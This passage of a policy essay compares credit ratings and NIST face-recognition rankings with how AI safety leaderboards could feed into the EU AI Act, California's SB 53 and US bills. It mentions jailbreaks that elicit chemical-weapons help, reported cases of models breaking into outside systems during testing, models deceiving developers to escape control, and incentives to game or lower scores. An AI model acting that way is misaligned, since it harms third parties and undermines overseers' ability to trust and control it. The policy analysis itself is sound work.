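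The commissioners approved the final settlement 5–0. According to the FTC, the company may not make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without competent and reliable testing to support them. The order doesn't require any particular NIST score.

Other companies use the ranking in their marketing, which NIST allows if they add that NIST hasn't endorsed them. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's search tests, including one against a gallery of 12 million people.

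Agencies that buy the technology can also read the results and keep using it. HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* reported that, after the 2019 findings, US Customs and Border Protection defended its use of face recognition and described the steps it took to make it reliable. The agency later supported a NIST evaluation of programs for travel and immigration. This is a sensible way for a buyer to use a ranking, but nothing obliged the agency to act on the results.

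### What happens after the match

NIST tests face recognition programs, not the finished products that contain them. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that the low error rates in its search test came mostly from excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. NIST also tests the programs on poorer images, but police may have only a dark, blurred frame from a shop's camera.

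People make the final decision, but Grother and colleagues excluded human performance from the scope of their 2019 study. Investigators often set the threshold to zero, so that the program always returns a list of, say, 50 faces, even if the suspect isn't in the database. The result then depends on the person who looks through the list, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in how well they do this and often do it badly.

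Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that a face recognition search using a still from a shop's security video had returned his old driving licence photo. Police then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had seen only the video, and the contractor picked Williams. The search system came from DataWorks Plus, which also supplied the Virginia State Police, and used programs from two companies whose software was in NIST's 2019 study. Better software might have prevented the false match, but police might also have avoided the arrest by checking where Williams was when the video was recorded.

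Virginia's law had separate rules for this part of the process. Police couldn't use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, and the state's model policy had to include procedures for a second examiner to confirm initial findings. Those rules probably protected better against a case like Williams's than the 98% mark did.

### How credit ratings acquired legal force

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades bonds from AAA down to D, and anything from BBB− up counts as investment grade. Moody's and Fitch use similar scales. The agencies revise their ratings when a borrower's prospects change, so the published lists work much like a continuously updated leaderboard.

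In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added credit ratings to its capital rule for brokers. A broker that counts a bond towards its capital must first deduct part of the bond's value, in case the price falls. The new rule allowed a smaller deduction if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated the bond investment grade. If the deduction were 7% for such bonds and 15% for others, a broker with $100 million of investment-grade bonds could count $93 million. If the agencies then downgraded the bonds below investment grade, the broker could count only $85 million, even though nobody at the SEC had examined them.

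Banking rules used ratings too. From 1936, federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. From 2002, ratings also helped set banks' capital requirements for mortgage securities, which are bonds paid from the repayments on thousands of home loans. A bank needed about $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages, but $1.6 million to hold $100 million of AAA securities backed by the same kind of mortgages.

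Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in 1999 that such rules had turned ratings into "regulatory licenses". A bond issuer would pay for a good rating even if investors learned nothing from it, because the rating let banks and brokers hold the bond more cheaply. If Partnoy was right, an agency could stay in business after its ratings stopped being accurate. Competition was also weak. The SEC's staff decided which agencies qualified without publishing a formal definition, and only three did at the end of 2002.

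### Who paid, and what failed

Until about 1970, the agencies sold their ratings to investors, but then they began charging bond issuers instead. The economist Lawrence White suggests in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that photocopiers may have been part of the reason, since they let investors share rating manuals without paying.

White also explains why the conflict of interest did less damage at first. Thousands of companies and governments issued ordinary bonds, so no single issuer mattered much to an agency. But a few investment banks arranged most of the mortgage securities, and each could take a lot of business elsewhere if it disliked a rating.

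The arrangers divided each pool of mortgages into layers, with the bottom layers taking losses first. Suppose the bottom layers make up 20% of the pool, the top 80% is rated AAA, and the lender recovers half of each defaulted loan. If a tenth of the borrowers default, the pool loses 5% and the AAA investors lose nothing. If half the borrowers default, the pool loses 25% and the AAA investors take part of the loss. The AAA rating therefore depended on how likely borrowers across the country were to default together. The agencies badly underestimated this likelihood, partly because their models relied on data from years of rising house prices.

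Arrangers could also tune their products to the test. S&P and Moody's gave bankers the software they used to rate collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged layers of other securities. The bankers could then rearrange a deal until it only just earned a AAA rating. Face recognition developers can't tune their algorithms to NIST's test photos in this way.

The agencies didn't always follow their own models either. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA layer than its main model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. This makes it hard to blame the failure entirely on honest mistakes in the model.

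According to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating. Banks had held less capital against these securities because the rules treated them as very safe.

### Errors that were expensive to admit

A credit rating agency can correct a rating at any time, but it may not want to. In early 2007, analysts at Moody's found that a coding error had raised the model's results for some complex European securities by 1.5 to 3.5 grades. The SEC reported in 2010 that the responsible committee had not corrected the ratings, partly out of concern for Moody's reputation.

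Corrections to a rating could also cause harm when rules depended on it. Insurance companies' capital requirements rise when a bond they hold loses its investment grade. In *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (2011), Andrew Ellul, Chotibhak Jotikasthira and Christian Lundblad found that insurers under more regulatory pressure were more likely to sell downgraded bonds. Prices fell when many insurers had to sell and later recovered, which suggests that the rule had pushed prices below what the bonds were worth.

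NIST has less reason to hide a mistake, because no developer pays it for a good score and a correction doesn't automatically force anyone to sell anything. Its agreement provides for rerunning tests if it finds errors. But developers must also promise not to bring legal claims over the evaluation, so they depend on NIST's willingness to recheck its results.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress responded in 2010 with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave every federal agency a year to review its rules for references to credit ratings. The agencies then had to replace those references with whatever standard of creditworthiness they considered appropriate. Congress had concluded that inaccurate ratings had contributed to the crisis, and it wanted financial companies to judge risks for themselves, although the law doesn't stop anyone from reading ratings.

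Regulators struggled to find replacements for credit ratings, as bank supervisors told Congress in 2011. The SEC removed ratings from its broker capital rule at the end of 2013, but did not remove them from a rule on trading during new share and bond offerings until 2023.

Each alternative to ratings has a weakness. Brokers may now use their own written procedures to decide whether a bond carries minimal credit risk, so the company making the judgment can benefit from a generous one. Bank regulators apply the same capital charge to nearly all corporate debt, so a bank needs as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for a loan to a risky one. Market prices react faster than ratings, but they can swing sharply in a panic, just when a capital rule should be steady.

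State insurance regulators, whom section 939A doesn't cover, had already tried hiring a different evaluator. Their experience shows that an independent evaluator can't prevent a regulator from setting a lenient requirement. From 2009 they replaced ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from the investment companies PIMCO and, later, BlackRock. The regulators hired the companies, so bond issuers had no say. Bo Becker and Marcus Opp, in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking* (2013), found that the new estimates measured risk reasonably well, but that the accompanying rules required insurers to hold much less capital.

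Defenders of ratings can fairly argue that Congress went too far. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds had a much better record than ratings of mortgage securities, and small banks can't afford to analyse every bond. But the better record came from a market where no single customer had much power over the agencies, and the rules treated every AAA rating the same, whichever market it came from.

Congress also asked the SEC to study a system in which someone other than the issuer would choose the agency that rates a complex security, much as the Gujarat trial assigned pollution auditors. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted such a system, so issuers still usually choose and pay the agencies.

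### Consulting a ranking or deferring to it

| | NIST's face recognition evaluation | Credit ratings before 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | A government agency | Private companies |
| Who pays | The government | Mostly the issuers of the bonds |
| What the tested party can see | Its results, but not the test photos | For CDOs, often the rating software itself |
| Legal effect of a result | None by itself; Virginia required a minimum score for approval | Capital requirements changed automatically |
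| Correction of errors | NIST can rerun the software; developers agree not to sue | Agencies can change a rating, at some cost to their reputation and sometimes to the market |

The FTC consulted NIST's ranking but had to explain why IntelliVision's place in it mattered, and the company could have disputed that explanation before a judge instead of settling. If NIST had made a mistake, the FTC could have dropped that part of the complaint and kept the rest. The SEC's 1975 rule deferred to credit ratings, so a downgrade changed a broker's capital even if the SEC disagreed with it, and the rule gave the broker no way to argue that the rating was wrong.

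Deferring to outside ratings can also weaken a regulator. An agency that leaves a judgement to someone else for 35 years has little reason to hire people who can make it, which is probably part of why replacements for the ratings were so hard to find. AI regulators would start with few people who can judge AI systems.

Rules that apply a ranking automatically have advantages, though. Companies know in advance what the law requires, small agencies can apply it cheaply, and lobbyists can't persuade officials to make exceptions. A regulator that only has to consult a ranking may ignore it.

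Virginia's law was in between. A program needed a score of at least 98%, but that didn't guarantee approval, because the purchasing division also had to consider differences between groups and exclude banned vendors. A mistakenly high score could therefore do less damage than a mistaken AAA rating. But the state depended on a federal agency's test, which could change or stop without the state's consent. NIST renamed the evaluation while Virginia's statute still used the old name, and at one point a lapse in federal funding halted updates to most of NIST's website.

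An AI law could make a bad score trigger an investigation automatically and leave the penalty to the regulator's judgement. For instance, an agency might have 30 days to open an inquiry or publish its reasons for declining. A mistaken bad score would take up some staff time, and the agency couldn't ignore an accurate one without explaining itself publicly. Granting permission to sell on the basis of a good score alone would be much riskier. If a pass on Gray Swan's tests entitled a developer to sell a model, the pass could be worth billions of dollars to companies that are also potential customers for Gray Swan's other services.

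## How current AI law could use leaderboard results

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require a model to reach a particular score on a leaderboard. Regulators can still use an outside score to open an inquiry or support a finding against a developer, and the developer can use one to rebut a finding. The EU's AI Act offers the clearest route for this, because the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and can run its own tests.

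### Benchmarks in the EU's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the EU. Article 51 allows officials to use benchmarks to decide whether a model is that capable. The law presumes that it is if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include size, training data, number of users and benchmark results.

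Capability leaderboards therefore matter more here than safety leaderboards. Suppose a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, using only 10²⁴ calculations. The presumption doesn't apply, but if the small model matches the large one on tests of programming and science, the Commission could cite those scores as a reason to designate it. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than expected from the number of calculations used to train it, and low scores would support that argument. This gives some developers a reason to want low scores, so officials should trust a low score only if the tester tried hard to get the model to do its best.

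The Act doesn't name any benchmarks. The Commission can add some through secondary legislation, but LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note gave work on the systemic-risk criteria low priority for the year but kept a review of the compute threshold.

Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds. A good leaderboard score doesn't fulfil that duty, but a bad one could weaken the developer's position, since it would struggle to defend its own testing as state of the art if an outsider had found a serious weakness for $58.

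Developers usually show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the code leaves many judgements about safety to the developers. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it cautiously counted refusals as successes, but another company could count them as failures and make its model look less dangerous. Martino Lena wants the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to keep a public list of such choices so that people can compare them. A leaderboard applies the same choices to every model, which makes the models easier to compare even if the choices are debatable.

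### From a score to an order

Suppose that on 1 March a leaderboard reports an easy jailbreak that makes a model sold across the EU give instructions for chemical weapons. The model already counts as having systemic risk.

The operator can't order an inquiry, but it can send its evidence to the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. *Article 90* of the Act (European Commission online text) allows the panel to issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, also provides for hearings, where the operator and the developer could both give evidence.

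| Step | What officials need | Use of the leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, and a majority of the panel | Could be the main evidence |
| Demand for documents (Article 91) | A need for the information to check compliance | Shows which documents to ask for |
| Official test (Article 92) | Inadequate documents, or a systemic risk to investigate | Shows what to test first |
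| Order to reduce the risk (Article 93) | A serious and substantiated concern arising from the official test | Background |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | One piece of evidence among many |

If at least 31 of the panel's 60 experts vote for an alert on 20 March and the alert is complete, the AI Office has until 3 April to decide whether to act. This deadline applies only to alerts from the panel, so an operator that writes to the Office directly has no right to an answer within two weeks.

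The Office would probably begin by demanding the records of the developer's own jailbreak tests. If those tests had found the same weakness in January and the developer had done nothing, the records would be much stronger evidence than the leaderboard. If the records were inconclusive, the Office could test the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, requires it to consult the board of member states first and allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

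The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July 2026. The Commission can ask for the same access the developer's employees have and make the developer switch off logging, so official testers can keep their questions secret even from a developer that hosts its own model. When appointing an expert, the Commission must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Gray Swan's sales to AI developers would count against it as an official tester, but the panel could still read its leaderboard.

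Suppose the developer releases a version with better filters in April, and the official test in May finds no working jailbreak. The Office would have little reason to order a repair, but it could still ask whether the developer had neglected its duties in March. The Commission could also accept a binding commitment from the developer to repeat the test before each update.

If the official test confirms the weakness, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales or order a recall. Article 93 expressly requires an official test only for the first of these powers, but a cautious Commission should apply the same condition to the other two.

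A fine requires more procedure. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents they cite, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file in confidence. The developer could use this stage to present good scores from other leaderboards, though these wouldn't disprove a confirmed jailbreak. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them.

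In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market, but it needs an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act. A leaderboard score probably wouldn't be enough for this finding, because having a model that someone can jailbreak isn't in itself an offence. Officials would have to connect the score to a duty, such as testing the model properly.

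### What the Commission has done so far

Officials have publicly used only the early part of this route. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and Anthropic later disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the Office had sent such requests, but she didn't name the companies. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

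Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, which is fair in the everyday sense of the word, but the Commission hadn't opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly in December or January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as replying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

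The companies' own disclosures, not a leaderboard, prompted these requests. The cases also raise a legal problem that a leaderboard would mostly avoid. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. FAR.AI and Gray Swan test models that customers can already use, so a developer couldn't claim the same exemption for their results.

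The AI Office will have to choose its cases carefully, and an outside ranking could help. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, before the Office's full powers took effect, that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

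A bad leaderboard score usually isn't a critical safety incident. Most of the law's categories of incident require injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to produce it. So Gray Swan could publish a cheating rate of 60% without creating any duty to report.

The score could be more useful as evidence that a developer had misled the public. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer writes that its safeguards reliably block help with chemical weapons, and a leaderboard then shows that a $60 attack defeats them. The law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the developer may have a defence for what it wrote before the result came out. That defence is much weaker if it repeats the statement a month later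 without checking it. A good score could help a developer by showing that it had grounds for its statement.

California officials cannot add a leaderboard threshold to SB 53's definitions by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft let the attorney general change the definitions that way, but the final law leaves changes to the legislature.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents. Illinois goes further and will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. An auditor could use a leaderboard to decide what to examine, and would have to explain any large gap between a developer's claims and its public scores.

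### Carnegie's advice on verification

SB 53 grew out of a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and set up a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, and government checks their claims.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, examines how to put that into practice. It recommends that California strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also recommends that officials decide how detailed companies' safety plans must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.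 Singer and colleagues value SB 53 partly because it produces evidence for later laws, when acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected.

Leaderboards fit this approach well as a cheap check on companies' claims. California could make them more useful with a small rule requiring a developer whose model does badly on a qualifying public test to publish an explanation or a correction within 30 days. The state wouldn't have to accept the score, but the ban on misleading statements would apply to the developer's response.

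### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Congress hasn't passed a law of this kind.

The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

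| Law or bill | Could an outside score trigger action? | Could it support a finding? | Could it rebut one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Informally, by drawing the attorney general's attention | Yes, that a safety claim was misleading | Yes, by showing that a claim was reasonable |
| RAISE Act, New York | Informally | Probably, much as in California | Probably |
| SB 315, Illinois | It could direct an auditor's attention | Yes, alongside the audit | Weakly, if the auditor had seen internal evidence |
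| FRONTIER Act (bill) | It could prompt questions to a verifier | Less easily, without federal safety standards | Yes, as a check on the verifier |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | It could prompt a closer look before approval, if testers had early access | Yes, alongside the verifier's report | Yes, but approval would need more |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | It could prompt a government test | Yes, but the government's own test would matter more | Weakly, against a government test |

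None of the entries for the bills is certain, since Congress may rewrite all three.

Most leaderboards test a model only after release, so they would contribute little to a first approval under MONITOR or SAFE. They would be more useful afterwards, when attackers have had time to find weaknesses that the official testers missed.

The White House also has an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is nonbinding, so missing the deadline would not break the law (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). A leaderboard could at least give the public something to compare with whatever the auditors report.

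### Advertising

Existing advertising law can apply to some companies that AI laws don't cover. The FTC expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the claim refers to tests, the advertiser needs tests that support it. The commission has already used a public ranking to challenge a company's claims, in its case against the face recognition company IntelliVision.

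A claim to be "the safest AI" may be too vague for anyone to disprove, but "blocks 97% of dangerous requests" is specific enough to check. An outside score of 60% could lead the FTC to ask for the company's evidence, although the two figures don't contradict each other if they come from different tests. The FTC would have a stronger case against a company that misquotes a leaderboard. Meta's leaderboard score for Llama 4 came from a different version of the model, which Meta didn't hide. A company that hid this would be advertising one product with another product's result.

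Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, without waiting for the FTC. A developer near the top of a ranking may have the money and the motive to challenge a rival's claims. But none of this affects a company that makes no claims about safety, or that advertises how little its model refuses.

### Public purchasing

FAR.AI has proposed that governments buy only models that meet its minimal standard. This would give the leaderboard some legal force without a new AI law, because public buyers can put requirements in their contracts. A sensible contract would specify the edition of the test and the exact system tested, and let the buyer repeat the test after an update.

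Procurement law limits what a buyer can demand of AI products. American federal agencies must generally allow open competition and can restrict it only as far as their needs require. A company that loses out can protest. An agency buying an AI agent to handle its files could easily justify a limit on cheating. It would have more trouble explaining why a tool for summarising letters must resist requests about nerve gas, because its own staff are unlikely to make them. That resistance mainly benefits the public, so Congress or the president may need to state that protecting the public in this way is a purpose of federal purchasing. In the EU, a buyer that asks for one organisation's certificate must also accept equivalent ones, so bidders would not have to rely on FAR.AI alone.

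The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out a more basic difficulty with a blueprint for federal regulation: its proposed audits and purchasing conditions depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. FAR.AI's standard partly addresses this, because it describes defences that some developers already use. But it covers only misuse, so a buyer would still need other tests for reliability, privacy and cheating.

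FAR.AI itself has asked for more than purchasing conditions. In September it joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by government.

### Duties that agencies already have

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that American public law already gives agencies much of the authority they need to keep evaluating AI after they start using it. Its opening example is a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it, but got the restriction removed at the last minute. A federal agency would have had a stronger basis for refusing the restriction, because the White House budget office told agencies in 2025 memos to monitor the AI they use and to keep contracts from blocking the necessary tests.

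For high-impact uses, agencies must test a system under realistic conditions before deployment, assess its effects, have someone who didn't build it review that assessment, and watch for later changes. Ho and colleagues connect these duties to older laws on agency performance, evidence-based policy and purchasing. They think benchmarks alone are a poor way to meet these duties, since a fixed test shows little about how people use a system in a particular office. They favour adding pilots, randomised trials and regular quality checks.

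Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI system to help decide claims. It could use a leaderboard to rule out models that often invent facts or cheat. It would then have to test the rest on its own claims and compare their decisions with those of experienced staff. After a model update, the agency could check the leaderboard again for early signs of problems, but it would need its own results to know whether claimants were worse off.

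These duties bind agencies, not developers, so they wouldn't protect private customers of a model that no agency buys. They also depend partly on memos that a president can replace, as happened in 2025, although the testing requirement survived that change. Ho and colleagues identify independence and money as the main obstacles. A legal duty to evaluate won't achieve much in an office without staff to do the work.

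### Objections and rules that would answer them

Officials can't use scores fairly without knowing how strong the evidence has to be. "Reason to suspect" may be enough for an alert, but a company facing a fine is entitled to stronger evidence. The law could require an official retest before any sanction, and fix the number of questions, the marking method and the level of confidence in advance. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers and the retest uses 1,000 requests. If the model gives 62 harmful answers, the measured rate is 6.2%, but the lower end of a one-sided 95% range is 4.9%, so the agency shouldn't find a breach. With 65 harmful answers, the lower end is 5.2%, so the agency should find one. The range allows for chance but not for marking errors, so the agency would also have to check the marking by hand.

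A developer could lose customers over a wrong score even if no official acts on it. American law gives testers fairly strong protection when they make honest mistakes. The loudspeaker company Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over a critical review, and the trial judge found that part of the review was false. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher in 1984 because it hadn't published the falsehood knowingly or recklessly. Some testers may have less protection in European countries, which have their own rules. A statute could protect any leaderboard operator that shows the developer the failed answers a week before publication, prints the developer's reply and promptly corrects errors. The protection wouldn't cover deliberate or reckless falsehoods. The agency would be responsible for any penalty, since it would have relied on its own retest.

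Developers may also gain too much influence over the rules or the testers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers for being much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI has endorsed a bill requiring outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company can support a good bill out of self-interest, so its endorsement is weak evidence for or against the bill. People also move between policy work and developers. Carnegie's report discloses that one of its authors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI. The law can at least set strict rules for the test that leads to a penalty. It could replace the EU's 12-month review of contracts with a ban on testers that have recently done business with any leading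 developer, and have the agency choose at random among the testers who qualify.

Official use would also give developers more reason to game their scores, as it did for credit ratings. The agency should avoid writing one leaderboard into law, use fresh questions for each retest, and never treat a good score as permission to sell. It should also retest some of the models that did well. If it picked three of 20 such models at random each quarter, a developer that had gamed its model's score would face a 15% chance of a retest in any quarter and about a 48% chance of at least one retest over a year.
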